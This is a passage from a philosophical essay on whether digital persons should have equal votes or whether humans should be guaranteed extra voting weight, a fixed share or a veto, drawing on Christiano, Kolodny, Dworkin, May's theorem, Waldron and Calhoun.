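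These measures have had little opposition. Tennessee's bill passed the state senate 26 to 6 and the house 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). The Oklahoma House of Representatives approved a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a study of the bills, reports that many share almost the same wording and that legislators took little advice from experts on AI or consciousness. Some sponsors gave religious reasons, and others wanted to keep companies responsible for the harm their products do.

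The laws change little for now, because no AI system had legal rights before they passed. AI Frontiers says that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary law, though this may be politically difficult, so The Regulatory Review goes too far in saying that the laws close the question permanently.

Legal personhood is also different from a right to vote. Corporations are legal persons that own property and sign contracts, but they cannot vote in public elections. A state could therefore let AI systems own property without letting them vote, and AI Frontiers suggests that legislators worried about AI voters could ban only AI voting. None of these laws can show that digital persons would have no moral claim to vote, because a legislature's decision about whom the law recognises can be unjust, as it was when states denied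 the vote to women.

### If moral status comes in degrees

So far we have assumed that digital persons and humans have equal moral status. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019) that beings with more developed psychological capacities have higher moral status. This is meant to explain why people count for more than mice. Someone might extend the view to voting and argue that humans should have weightier votes because they have higher status than digital persons.

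But humans would not necessarily have the highest moral status. Bostrom and Shulman think that some digital minds could be "super-patients", beings with higher moral status than humans. They also report Kagan's view that a baby's status is higher because of what it could become. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that could develop into a superintelligence might have much higher status than a baby. Suppose that a society weighted votes by status, and that each digital person had twice the status of a human. If there were ten digital persons for every human, the human share of the vote would fall from 9.1% to 4.8%.

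Howells-Whitaker and Lazar oppose ranking persons by how sentient they are, which they say would amount to a caste system. They point out that such a ranking could also apply among humans. Some people feel pleasure and pain much less strongly than others, and it would be appalling to give them lower standing for that reason. Rawls avoided such rankings by requiring only a minimum of the two moral powers, above which everyone is equal. He compared this to a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre is.

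Such a threshold would prevent humans from claiming extra votes because they are a higher kind of being. It would also protect humans if digital persons turned out to be wiser, more sensitive or more capable than any human.

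## Why an unequal vote is said to deny equal standing

A supporter of guaranteed power for humans can accept that humans are not a higher kind of being than digital persons, and say that the extra votes are only a safeguard. Many democratic theorists would answer that unequal votes create a ranking even if nobody believed in one beforehand. We can put their case as an argument:

1. A society's institutions must treat its members as equals, in ways that the members can see.
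2. A vote is a share of authority over the other members.
3. A rule that gives one kind of member a larger share of that authority, because of how its members came into existence, ranks that kind above the others.
4. So a guaranteed human weight ranks humans above digital persons, and does not treat digital persons as equals.

Few democrats deny that votes carry authority. The dispute is mostly about whether equal treatment requires equal votes, and whether unequal votes always rank some people above others.

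### Equality that people can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the principle that a just society advances the interests of all its members equally. People disagree about what this requires, are fallible and biased, and tend to understand their own interests better than other people's. Christiano argues that under these conditions, each citizen has a fundamental interest in being able to see that society treats them as an equal.

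A committee of experts could divide everything fairly without consulting anyone, but citizens who disagreed with it could not tell its fairness from favouritism. With an equal say, they might still lose, but they could see that nobody's judgement counted for more than theirs. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* summarises the argument as the claim that only democracy meets both the demand for equality and the demand that people can see it. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) calls this combination public equality, which he thinks requires an equal say in collective decisions, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and association, and an economic minimum.

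Suppose a constitution guarantees humans a third of the power, which makes each human vote worth five digital votes. Its drafters say humans would not be safe with less. They may be right, but they are human, so they are likely to overestimate the danger to themselves and underestimate the harm to others. A digital person can see that its vote counts for a fifth of a human's, but it cannot check the drafters' motives.

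Christiano would protect people who lose votes by limiting what the majority may do. In his view, a democratic decision has no authority if it clearly violates public equality, and a court may then strike it down. He thinks a legislature would commit such a violation if it barred one innocent citizen from an election or two. A universal stipend too small to feed a human would presumably violate the economic minimum, so a court could overturn it without giving any human an extra vote. This works only if the courts judge well and the majority obeys them. Christiano thinks the case for judicial review is mostly empirical, and he is not sure that it holds for American courts.

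His view still leaves some room for a human guarantee. He says an equal say is inherently just where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops, though he does not say this is the only case where it is just. Someone who believed humans would have more at stake could therefore accept the argument about visible equality and still ask for extra votes for them. He also thinks a persistent minority can have a complaint even when its votes are equal.

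### A share of authority

Votes protect the people who cast them, but they also decide what other people must do. If they only gave protection, it might be reasonable to give more votes to people in more danger. *Why Voting Rights Matter* (Ceva and Mazzola 2026), an article about migrants, describes democratic voters as holding authority over one another. Together they settle the rules they will all live under, and each has this power only over people who have it too. If one human vote is worth five digital votes, each human has five times as much say over a digital person's life as that digital person has over the human's.

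How much say a vote gives depends on how we measure it. One measure is its formal weight, the amount one ballot adds to the result under the rules. Fixed shares and multipliers make formal weights unequal.

A voter's chance of being decisive is the chance that the result would change if that voter switched sides. This chance does not always match the formal weight of the vote. Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so the one with 2 votes is decisive as often as the others. And if 45 billion out of 88 billion voters always vote together, nobody outside that bloc is ever decisive, although every vote has the same weight. Under lottery voting, which Saunders (2010) describes in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, everyone casts a ballot and one drawn at random decides the result. Each voter then has the same chance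 of being decisive, however the others vote.

If every voter under majority rule chose by tossing a fair coin, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote would be roughly the square root of 2/(πn), where n is the number of other voters. For n = 88 billion, that is about 1 in 370,000. If each human ballot counted as five, a human's chance would rise to about 1 in 133,000 and a digital person's would fall to about 1 in 663,000. Real voters do not toss coins, and unless an election is very close, the chance is practically zero for everyone.

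*Weightless Votes*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, concludes that individuals have no coherent interest in the weight of their votes, and that the doctrine of one person, one vote instead protects the power of numerical groups. If so, a digital person with a fifth of a vote has lost almost nothing of use. But the complaint about standing concerns the status the law gives a whole group, however useful or useless a single vote is.

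The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished influence from impact in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990). Impact is the difference a person can make through their own vote, while influence also includes the difference they can make by persuading others. Equal impact requires that every competent citizen have the same vote and that districts have equal populations. Dworkin thought equal impact was not enough for democracy, because a citizen whom the government censors still has as much impact as anyone else.

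Yet Dworkin also rejected equal influence as an ideal. He argued that it would require persuasive or widely admired people to hold back, and that citizens who worried about their share of influence would be treating politics as a resource to divide up instead of a search for the right decision. He thought a billionaire's influence was objectionable because it came from unjust wealth. By that reasoning, humans could not demand extra votes merely because digital persons argued better, though they would have a complaint if digital persons gained their influence by unfairly controlling the media. But the extra say that a guarantee gives humans comes from the law, not from persuasion, so Dworkin's defence of unequal influence does not apply to it.

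Giving everyone's vote the same weight may also not be enough for political equality. From 1962 to 1983, First Nations citizens in Australia had the right to vote but, unlike other citizens, were not required to. Their ballots counted the same as anyone's. Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, argues that the law still made them less equal politically, because legislators had designed it so that they would vote less often. Most theorists hold that political equality means an equal opportunity for influence, while Wodak thinks that actual influence matters. A fifth of a vote gives a digital person less of both, so the argument against a human guarantee does not depend on which view is right.

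### What makes one person another's inferior

The American philosopher Niko Kolodny came to the subject by teaching undergraduates. Writing about *The Pecking Order*, his book on social hierarchy, Kolodny (2024) recalls being dissatisfied with the usual justifications of democracy. He found that many of them overlooked part of democracy's appeal, which is that it puts citizens into relations of equality.

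According to Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues by elimination. Even in a state that met every claim its people have to better conditions, and used force only where it was justified, people would have a complaint if a few of them ruled over the rest. Neither a claim to better conditions nor a right against force can explain this complaint, so Kolodny infers that people also have a claim not to be anyone's inferior. He counts three things that can make them inferior: others having more power, having more authority, and receiving more regard.

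Many such differences are harmless. A patient follows a surgeon's orders for only a few weeks, and an employee can resign. Kolodny says an inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, if people can escape it, if it covers only a few matters, or if the people involved are equals in some other relationship. Officials have more power than ordinary citizens for years at a time, but citizens with equal influence over elections can remove them.

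Few of these factors would help justify guaranteed power for humans. The guarantee would last as long as the constitution, and a digital person could not escape it by becoming human. A fixed share or a multiplier would apply to every subject the legislature dealt with. Human voters would not hold office, so no election could take away their extra power. A veto limited to a few subjects would be easier to defend, and equal rights in the courts and at work would also help.

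Kolodny's theory could also cover digital persons, although *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy* (Kolodny, 2022) refers to inferiority to "another natural individual", which could be read as meaning only humans. The phrase is probably meant to leave out companies and states. A digital person is not natural in the everyday sense, but it is an individual with plans of its own, and it could have the same reasons as a human for not wanting a superior.

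James Lindley Wilson offers a different theory from Kolodny's in *Democratic Equality* (2019). Bagg's *Review of Democratic Equality* explains Wilson's view that political equals owe one another "appropriate consideration", which means that citizens and their representatives must seriously engage with other people's judgements before making up their own minds. Good institutions reduce what Wilson calls deliberative neglect, in which people with power ignore some citizens' views. He condemns the unequal votes that the US Senate and the Electoral College give citizens because this inequality does not reduce any important neglect.

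This theory is the most promising of the three for defenders of a human guarantee. A digital majority that could win every election without humans might stop listening to them, and extra weight for human votes would give politicians a reason to pay attention. But too much weight would lead politicians to neglect digital voters instead. A party that all humans supported could almost ignore digital voters if humans had half the power, but not if they had a third, so a third would be easier to defend.

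Bagg objects that people cannot observe whether other citizens have really considered their views. People who lose a bitter political fight are unlikely to feel better when told that their opponents listened carefully, but they can check that their votes counted equally. This is Christiano's point about visibility, which would matter more between humans and digital persons because they might find each other's minds hard to read.

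### Five unequal votes

Only some unequal voting schemes rank people. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving nearly every adult a vote and better-educated people two or more. He rejected extra votes for wealth and wanted even the poorest citizen to be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also wanted a cap so that the educated could not outvote everyone else. Mill openly ranked people's political judgement, but he did not divide them into fixed kinds, since anyone could in principle pass the examination.

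Schooling depended heavily on class, so Mill's ranking would have been more rigid than it looked. Estlund, in *One Person, at Least One Vote?*, defends the principle of plural voting but concedes that people could reasonably suspect any educational test of favouring a race or class. Mill's reasoning would also be dangerous for humans to rely on, because digital persons would get the extra votes if they studied more and reasoned better.

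Suppose that a lottery before each election gives one voter in ten a second vote. Nobody would think the winners superior, and they might lose next time, but the votes would still be unequal, and some people could object to that. Wodak similarly argues that if a state assigned the duty to vote at random, the people left out could not complain of discrimination but could complain of political inequality. A single lottery at birth for a lifelong second vote would be worse. Politicians would learn to court the double voters, who would become a privileged class even though everybody knew they had only been lucky.

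Extra votes for parents are harder to classify. If the extra vote belongs to the child and the parent only casts it, the rule gives children a vote and adults still have one each. If it belongs to the parent, parents have more authority than childless people, including those who wanted children and could not have them. That may be unfair. But many people become parents at some point, and they would lose the extra vote when their children grew up, so the rule would not create a permanent upper class.

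A small region can have much more voting weight than its population warrants without implying that anyone is inferior. At the 2020 census California had about 68 times as many people as Wyoming, yet each state has two US senators. Few people infer that Wyomingites are superior, and a Californian can move to Wyoming. The rule may still be unjust, as Wilson thinks. Extra weight for a region can also disguise extra weight for one group within it. Alabama's unequal districts greatly favored Lowndes County, which was about four-fifths Black but had no registered Black voters at the start of 1965, so in practice the extra weight went to white people.

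Extra voting weight for biological humans has none of the features that make the other cases easier to accept. A digital person could not qualify for it by studying, moving house, having a child or being luckier next time. If technology let humans become digital persons, humans could leave the favoured group, but no digital person could join it. This is another reason to compare the rule with extra votes for one race or one sex.

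### A minority with extra votes

That comparison is not decisive, because extra votes could also go to a group at the bottom of society. Estlund suggests that a society with a history of injustice might consider extra votes for groups whose liberties or interests are under lasting threat. Suppose a country gave two votes to each member of a minority it once enslaved. Members would be born into the group, and outsiders could not join. Yet the minority might still be poorer than everyone else and more likely to go to prison, so it would be strange to say the law had placed it at the top of society.

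So extra votes for people of one kind do not always rank that kind above the others, and the premise needs an exception for rules that only make up for a disadvantage. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* goes further, arguing that people whose votes differ in weight can still relate to one another as equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones. *Unjust Equal Relations* likewise holds that concern for how people relate to one another may sometimes be a reason to depart from one person, one vote.

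Whether humans would resemble such a minority depends on who held power outside elections. At first, humans would probably own the computers and run the courts, and they might be able to switch digital persons off. Extra votes would then strengthen a group that was already dominant. If digital persons later came to own nearly everything and do nearly all the work, extra votes might only keep humans from becoming subordinate. Any guarantee that takes effect when the human share of the population falls below a fixed level could therefore start too early, because digital persons could outnumber humans long before they were as powerful. The rule would then give human votes extra weight while humans were still dominant.

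A temporary guarantee might seem less like a ranking than a permanent one would. Estlund quotes the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted every citizen to have the vote but in 1920 accepted temporary exclusions to avoid "too sudden an influx of inexperienced voters". A billion new digital voters in one year would be a sudden influx, but they might not be inexperienced, since copies of an adult mind would start with everything the original knew. A guarantee for humans that expired after a few elections would also stop protecting them just as they became a very small share of the population.

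### Judging votes by their results

The American philosopher Richard Arneson denies that anyone is owed an equal vote for its own sake. According to adambrown.info's summary of his 2004 paper *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, he thinks we should choose even between democracy and autocracy by asking which gives the best results. If Arneson is right, extra votes for humans are justified whenever they lead to better decisions, and digital persons could not then complain that having fewer votes denies them equal standing.

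Humans could not count on this helping them, because good results for digital persons matter too, and there could be far more digital persons than humans. If there were a thousand digital persons for every human, and each lost a thousandth of what a guarantee gained each human, the losses would cancel out the gains. A guarantee that saved humans from starvation would probably still pass the test, but one that mainly kept their electricity cheap might not.

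If humans judge the results, they will tend to overrate whatever suits humans, which was Christiano's reason for wanting an equal say. People also seem to want more from government than good results. Wodak quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse, who thought that a kindly dictator could share out material goods equally and still treat people unequally in a way that mattered morally. Arneson can reply that such a dictatorship would be fine if it gave the best results, but many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that everyone should have a vote.

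Charles Beitz, another American philosopher, thinks procedures should be fair but denies that fairness always requires equal power. In *Political Equality* (1989) he called the demand for equal procedural opportunities "the simple view" and rejected it. He argued that the terms on which citizens take part in politics are fair if nobody could reasonably refuse them. He judged whether a refusal would be reasonable by three interests of citizens: recognition as equals, equitable treatment, and well-informed public deliberation.

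Both sides could appeal to Beitz. Humans might reasonably refuse equal votes if these exposed them to ruin, and digital persons might reasonably refuse a rule that publicly marked them as lesser citizens. His account does not settle in advance which side would win, but it shows that someone can take political equality seriously without treating every unequal vote as a wrong. *Having Enough of a Say* (2025) makes the related point that one can justify one person, one vote without believing that political power must be equal. If people need only enough say, the size of the inequality matters. A fifth of a vote might be enough, but a thousandth probably would not be.

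### Protection without insult

Perhaps the most natural defence of guaranteed power for humans is that it would not insult anybody. Estlund argues that moral equality directly rules out only inequalities that rest on a belief in unequal moral worth, and humans could want protection without believing they were worth more. Digital persons might still feel insulted, but Estlund thinks such feelings count against an arrangement only if they are reasonable. He points out that many white Americans may feel diminished as the non-white share of the population grows, and that this does not show any injustice. By the same reasoning, humans could not demand extra votes merely because they found it humiliating to be outnumbered.

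Egalitarians can agree with all of this, because their main complaint is about power. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that the case for democracy is primarily that it avoids insulting people. A master who is always polite to his servants still has power over them. *Democracy and Social Equality*, however, argues from a series of cases that political inequality goes with social inequality only in some circumstances. This is plausible where the difference in power is small or concerns only a few issues, but much less plausible where one group can never lose a vote.

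The protective defence is also harder to make because Rawls requires that people with less political liberty be able to accept the inequality. On Estlund's reading, they must get better protection of their other liberties in return. The two votes for an oppressed minority might fail this test, which could mean the test is too strict. A guarantee that protects humans from digital persons would fail it too, unless it also made digital persons safer or freer.

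Giving people extra votes for their protection does not limit how they can use those votes. If humans received half the voting power to defend themselves, they could vote together, win over a single digital person, and ration the electricity that digital persons run on or tax them to pay for human luxuries. Courts could strike down the worst of these laws, but nobody could stop humans from using their extra votes to gain ordinary advantages. A rule that let humans block only direct threats to their lives or food supply would give them much less power over digital persons.

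## The democratic case against minority vetoes and entrenched shares

Some democratic theorists object to vetoes and reserved shares as ways of making decisions, whether or not they imply that some people rank above others. They argue that majority rule is fair both to voters and to proposals, and that departures from it mostly help people who already do well under existing law. If they are right, guaranteed power for humans needs a justification even if nobody sees it as ranking humans above digital persons.

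### May's theorem

The American mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, considered a group choosing between two options, where each voter favours one of them or is indifferent. He proved that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions:

1. Every possible set of ballots gives a definite result, which may be a tie.
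2. If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same (anonymity).
3. If every voter switches to the opposite side, the result switches too (neutrality).
4. If an option is tied or winning and a voter moves towards it, that option wins (positive responsiveness).

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of ballots on each side matters. If the sides are equal and everybody switches, the numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Now suppose one side has more voters. If the extra voters were indifferent, there would be a tie. As soon as one of them chooses that side, positive responsiveness makes it win, and it still wins when the others join, so the larger side always wins.

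A two-thirds rule satisfies anonymity, which requires treating all voters alike, as Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* notes, but it fails neutrality, which requires treating all options alike. If 60 of 100 voters support a new law and 40 oppose it, the old law stays. If all 100 then switch sides, the old law still stays. A neutral supermajority, meaning a threshold above half that applies whichever group is in the minority, is therefore neutral between groups of voters but not between options. Calling the first result a tie would not solve the problem, because one more supporter would then have to be enough to win, and 61 votes still fall short of two-thirds. The old law would also remain in force during the supposed tie.

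A vote multiplier treats the options alike but violates anonymity, the condition that the result must not depend on who casts which ballot. Suppose a human whose ballot counts as five votes supports a proposal that three digital persons oppose. The proposal passes by five to three. If the human swaps ballots with one of the digital persons, it fails by seven to one. A fixed human share violates anonymity in the same way. A human veto also violates anonymity, and it treats the options differently because it can only block change.

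May's theorem does not prove that majority rule is the only fair procedure. Lottery voting also treats voters and options equally, but it falls outside the theorem because the same ballots can produce different results. With three or more options, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so there may be no majority winner. Someone who thinks humans have a special claim to protection will reject anonymity, the condition that the result must not depend on who cast which vote, but they then owe digital persons a reason for rejecting it.

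### Choosing a rule without knowing one's side

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule people should choose if they wanted to get their way as often as possible but did not know how they would vote on future proposals. His answer was majority rule, and Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

Suppose each of five voters is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others do. Under majority rule, a voter gets the result they want about 69% of the time. This falls to 62.5% if changing the law takes four votes out of five, and to 53% if it takes all five. Majority rule satisfies the larger side, so it satisfies as many voters as possible each time. When everyone has the same chance of being on the larger side, it gives each voter the best chance of getting the result they want.

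This argument assumes that nobody is more likely than anyone else to be on the losing side. If 80 billion digital persons always voted together against 8 billion humans, majority rule would still satisfy the most people, but it would satisfy the same people every time. A human who knew this would have no reason to choose a rule as if they might turn out to be a digital person. Whether people who always lose are owed something more is a separate question.

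Rae also assumed that it is as bad for people when a law they oppose passes as when a law they want fails. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had favoured higher voting thresholds to protect individuals from burdens the government might impose on them. Rae replied that this makes sense only if unwanted action is much worse than unwanted inaction, which might not be true for humans. If an equal stipend became too small to feed them, a rule that made laws harder to change would make it harder to save them.

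*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* partly answers the objection that majority rule ignores how much people care. In its model of large elections, where voting is voluntary and takes some effort, majority rule picks the option with the greater total benefit because people with more at stake are more likely to vote. A two-thirds rule instead gives the preferences of voters on the protected side four times as much weight. But turnout can't correct for everything. If there were ten digital persons for each human, humans would cast only one ballot in six even if all of them voted and half of the digital persons stayed at home.

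### Which minority, and for how long?

The American political scientist Robert Dahl asked how defenders of minority power decide which minorities should get it. In *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001), he pointed out that the US Senate gives extra representation to people in small states, although they don't seem to need protection more than poor people or racial minorities do. He could find no general principle for singling them out.

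Defenders of a human guarantee can argue that humans would be heavily outnumbered and easy to harm, but other groups might be too. Among 80 billion digital persons, there could be a million who run on an obsolete chip that only one factory still makes. They would be far more outnumbered than humans, and a vote to close the factory could kill them. Giving every endangered group a veto might prevent the legislature from passing anything, while giving one only to humans would require a reason other than danger.

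Dahl also observed that people sometimes need new laws to protect their rights, and a minority with blocking power can stop those laws. For decades, Southern senators blocked civil rights bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators prolong debate indefinitely.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what rights there are. He argues that people who entrench their own view of rights trust their own judgement and distrust that of everyone who might later want to change the rule. Waldron thinks this distrust fits badly with the respect for people's judgement that makes us want to give them rights.

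This objection is especially strong when most of the people a rule will bind do not exist yet. Suppose 8 billion humans adopt a guarantee for themselves that nobody can amend without the consent of a human majority. A century later, 800 billion digital persons might live under it, and they could not change it by themselves even if they all agreed. Similarly, under Article V of the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

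Waldron's argument against letting courts strike down laws, in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), applies only to societies in which most people care about rights, including those of minorities. If a digital majority didn't care about humans' rights, humans could accept Waldron's argument and still want protection. But people drafting a constitution before that majority existed could only guess whether it would care.

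### Rules that favour existing law

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that supermajority rules can hurt the minorities that people expect them to help. One of his examples has eight voters, in two groups of three and one group of two. Under majority rule, a law needs five votes, so any two groups can pass it together and all three have equal bargaining power. If the threshold rises to six, the two larger groups can still pass a law together, but neither can pass one with only the smallest group, which therefore loses all its influence.

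Humans could easily be the smallest group. If they made up 9.1% of voters, they could not block a proposal by themselves under a two-thirds rule. They would need a threshold of about 91%, which would also let any other 9.1% of voters block proposals.

McGann also points out that a supermajority rule protects the wording of a law, while the law's effects can change with technology. A law that lets the owner of a computer switch it off does no harm while computers are only tools. If persons ran on them, the same law would give owners power over life and death, and a minority that benefited could block every attempt to repeal it. A dominant group can use supermajority rules to protect itself against the majority of the next generation, McGann says, and in this case most of that generation might be digital.

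He prefers majority rule because losing groups can offer some members of the majority a better deal and form a new coalition with them. This argument works well for countries like the Netherlands, where different combinations of parties take turns in government. Majority rule would help humans if digital persons disagreed enough about other things to need human allies, but not if they voted together on everything that mattered to humans.

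The American political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg examines the history of such rules in *Counting the Many* (2014). *When Should the Majority Rule?* (Levitsky and Ziblatt 2025) cites her observation that limits on majorities have often benefited powerful groups. These groups include slaveholders in the American South and, later, defenders of racial segregation.

### Which limits does a democracy need?

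Levitsky and Ziblatt, who also wrote *Tyranny of the Minority* (2023), would protect individual liberties and the democratic process from majorities, but would let majorities decide elections and ordinary legislation.

Thailand shows what can happen when a reserved share decides who governs. After the 2023 election, a coalition of eight parties held 312 of the 500 seats in the elected house, or 62%. But 250 military-appointed senators also voted on the prime minister. The coalition held only 42% of the combined 750 seats, and its candidate lost.

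The Thai senators had a third of the votes, the share that a constitution might guarantee to humans. A united human third would have the same effect, because a coalition with 62% of the digital seats would have only about 41% of the legislature. Humans would at least have elected their representatives, whereas the generals had chosen the senators, but the result would be just as bad for the digital majority that had won the election.

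The American political scientist Barry Weingast gives a practical reason for such limits. Powerful minorities that fear losing everything in an election may turn against democracy, as Chilean landowners did when they supported the military coup of 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that special protections can help a country become democratic, but doubt that it needs them permanently. Norway, for example, ended the extra representation of rural areas in 1952 and abolished its upper house in 2009, and remains stable. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden place unusually few limits on majorities, and Freedom House scored them between 97 and 100 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in 2024.

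These examples count against the idea that democracy always needs minority vetoes, but they are weaker evidence about a society of humans and digital persons. Levitsky and Ziblatt themselves suggest that low inequality, generous welfare states and divisions that cut across one another make majority rule safer in rich countries. Such a society might lack all three if digital persons owned most of the wealth and voted as a bloc.

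### Calhoun's concurrent majority

John C. Calhoun, a slaveholder who represented South Carolina in the US Senate, developed the best-known argument for giving groups a veto. In the *Disquisition on Government*, which appears in the collection *Union and Liberty*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. People feel their own interests more strongly than other people's, so those who have power tend to abuse it.
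2. Elections make officials answer to voters, but this only gives power to the majority, which will abuse it too.
3. The same law can benefit one group and ruin another, even if it treats everyone alike on paper.
4. Written limits on government are not enough, because the majority controls how officials interpret them.
5. So each major interest in society needs a veto, or a separate say in making and carrying out the laws.

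Calhoun called the agreement of all these interests the concurrent majority, as opposed to the numerical majority, which is a majority of individuals. He thought vetoes would lead to compromise because every side would want to avoid anarchy.

Much of Calhoun's argument would appeal to defenders of a human guarantee. He pointed out that even equal taxes enrich people who get more back from government spending than they pay. The equal stipend is a similar case. The fourth step of his argument also explains why humans might not trust the courts to protect them, especially if digital persons appointed all the judges.

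But Calhoun wanted vetoes above all to protect slavery. In an 1837 speech, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Slavery a Positive Good*, he said that Congress had no right even to discuss slavery. In his March 1850 speech, *The Clay Compromise Measures*, he warned that the North might soon have 40 senators to the South's 28, and asked for a constitutional amendment to restore the South's power to protect itself. Enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population, would have had no part in that power. Calhoun held that liberty was "a reward to be earned" and that not everyone deserved it.

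James Read, in Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021), thinks Calhoun's argument can be partly separated from his use of it. Calhoun's account of how a lasting majority exploits a minority could also apply to a country divided by religion or language. *Calhoun's concurrent majority as a generality norm* defends group vetoes as a way to prevent laws that single people out. In 1994, the American legal scholar Lani Guinier suggested supermajority rules to protect Black voters, a minority Calhoun had not meant to protect.

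Read also asks why Calhoun counted slaveholders as a minority in need of protection but not the people they enslaved. By the first step of Calhoun's own argument, nobody needed a veto more than enslaved people did, because their owners had almost unlimited power over them. So he plainly misapplied his argument. But if he had applied it consistently and given both groups a veto over new laws, enslaved people could have blocked harsher slave laws, but slavery would have remained legal because slaveholders could have blocked abolition.

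Calhoun also described a veto over carrying out existing laws, which enslaved people could have used to stop the state from enforcing slavery. But any group could use so strong a veto to suspend taxes or the criminal law, which could make government impossible. A veto over only new laws preserves whatever injustice is already legal. His remedy is therefore faulty even without his racism, though his warning that majorities abuse their power is still a good one.

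Calhoun also did not behave as his theory predicted. He expected vetoes to make everyone compromise, yet in the 1837 speech he called "concession or compromise" fatal where slavery was concerned. Jay Cost, in Liberty Matters (2021), calls the concurrent majority unworkable and compares it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

### A human veto over property, computing and legal status

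A human veto might cover only the subjects on which humans had most to lose, such as property, computing resources and the legal status of digital persons, leaving most legislation to the majority. But digital persons would most need new laws on those same subjects if humans still owned the computers when the veto took effect.

Suppose the legislature proposes to let digital persons buy, at a fair price, the machines they run on. Every digital person and nearly half of all humans support the proposal, but the human veto defeats it. The owners keep the machines and much of their power over the digital persons who run on them.

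A human veto over computing resources could stop the digital majority from diverting electricity from farms and water pumps to data centres, the sort of threat that makes a guarantee attractive. But humans could also use the veto to block a law that gave every digital person enough processor time to stay conscious. Both laws concern who gets electricity, so the subject of a law does not show whether blocking it would protect humans or oppress digital persons.

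A human veto over legal status is the hardest of the three to justify. Emma, the emulated brain in Bradley and Saad's example, could not own property or choose to sign a contract. If a society gave people like her the vote but left those rules in place, a human veto could preserve them for as long as most humans liked them. Humans may have a real interest in some questions of status, such as who may make copies, but they have much less claim to decide whether another person can resign from a job.

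Humans might even block reforms they thought were fair. In laboratory experiments in 1987, James Laing and Benjamin Slotznick found that people with blocking power sometimes defend an arrangement they would like to change, because they fear what further changes might follow. Calhoun reasoned the same way about slavery when he warned that one concession would lead to another. The British political theorist Brian Barry pointed out that groups can also use a veto to extract favours. Humans could refuse to approve a useful power station, for example, until digital persons agreed to pay them.

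These objections would be weaker if digital persons already had secure rights to own property, leave an employer and keep running, because a veto would then preserve fairer laws. If a society gives humans a veto before it grants those rights, humans will be able to block them.

### Rights that majority rule presupposes

Critics of vetoes still have to say what should happen when a majority threatens someone's basic rights. In 2008, for example, about 52% of California voters approved a ban on same-sex marriage, months after the state's supreme court recognised a right to it. Many people think such a right should not depend on a bare majority.

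The American philosopher Samuel Freeman defended constitutional limits in 1990 as a form of precommitment. Free and equal citizens might foresee that a majority of them could one day be tempted to violate the rights of the rest, and agree in advance to prevent it. By doing so, they would be using their power to govern themselves. People often compare precommitment to Ulysses telling his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

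Waldron replies that Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared only a moment of madness, while citizens who come to disagree with an old constitution may have changed their minds after careful thought. The comparison is even weaker if humans write the guarantee before most digital persons exist, because Ulysses had himself tied up, whereas humans would be tying up somebody else. Freeman could answer that the test is what free and equal citizens would agree to. Digital persons might well agree to protect everyone's basic rights, but it is harder to see why they would agree to each have a fifth of a human's vote.

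In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should mainly keep the democratic process open. They should protect speech and voting, and help minorities whom other groups refuse to deal with out of prejudice. On this view, a digital majority could not use majority rule to justify taking away humans' votes, because a majority has authority only if everyone can take part.

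This would justify entrenching substantial protections for humans. A constitution could secure each human's equal vote and freedom to organise, and arguably enough food to stay alive and take part in politics. It could give digital persons the same political rights and enough electricity to keep running. Courts could enforce these rights against the majority, as Christiano also proposes. Levitsky and Ziblatt would accept most of this, and say that even a minority veto could be justified if it protected only fundamental rights or the democratic process.

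But the argument does not extend to a guaranteed third of the seats. Majority rule can work without reserved seats, and a rule that makes one person's vote count five times as much as another's conflicts with the equal vote that Ely wanted to protect. He defended the decision in *Reynolds* partly because legislators who owe their seats to unequal districts have little reason to redraw those districts. Humans with a guaranteed third of the seats and a veto over amendments would have just as little reason to give them up.

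## Counting votes when persons can copy themselves

The arguments for majority rule take the list of voters as given. May's theorem, for example, applies to a fixed group of voters and does not cover a voter who can add members to the group. Humans can add voters only slowly, because a child usually can't vote for about 18 years, and may then vote against the parents. A digital person might add a dozen adult voters in an afternoon by copying itself.

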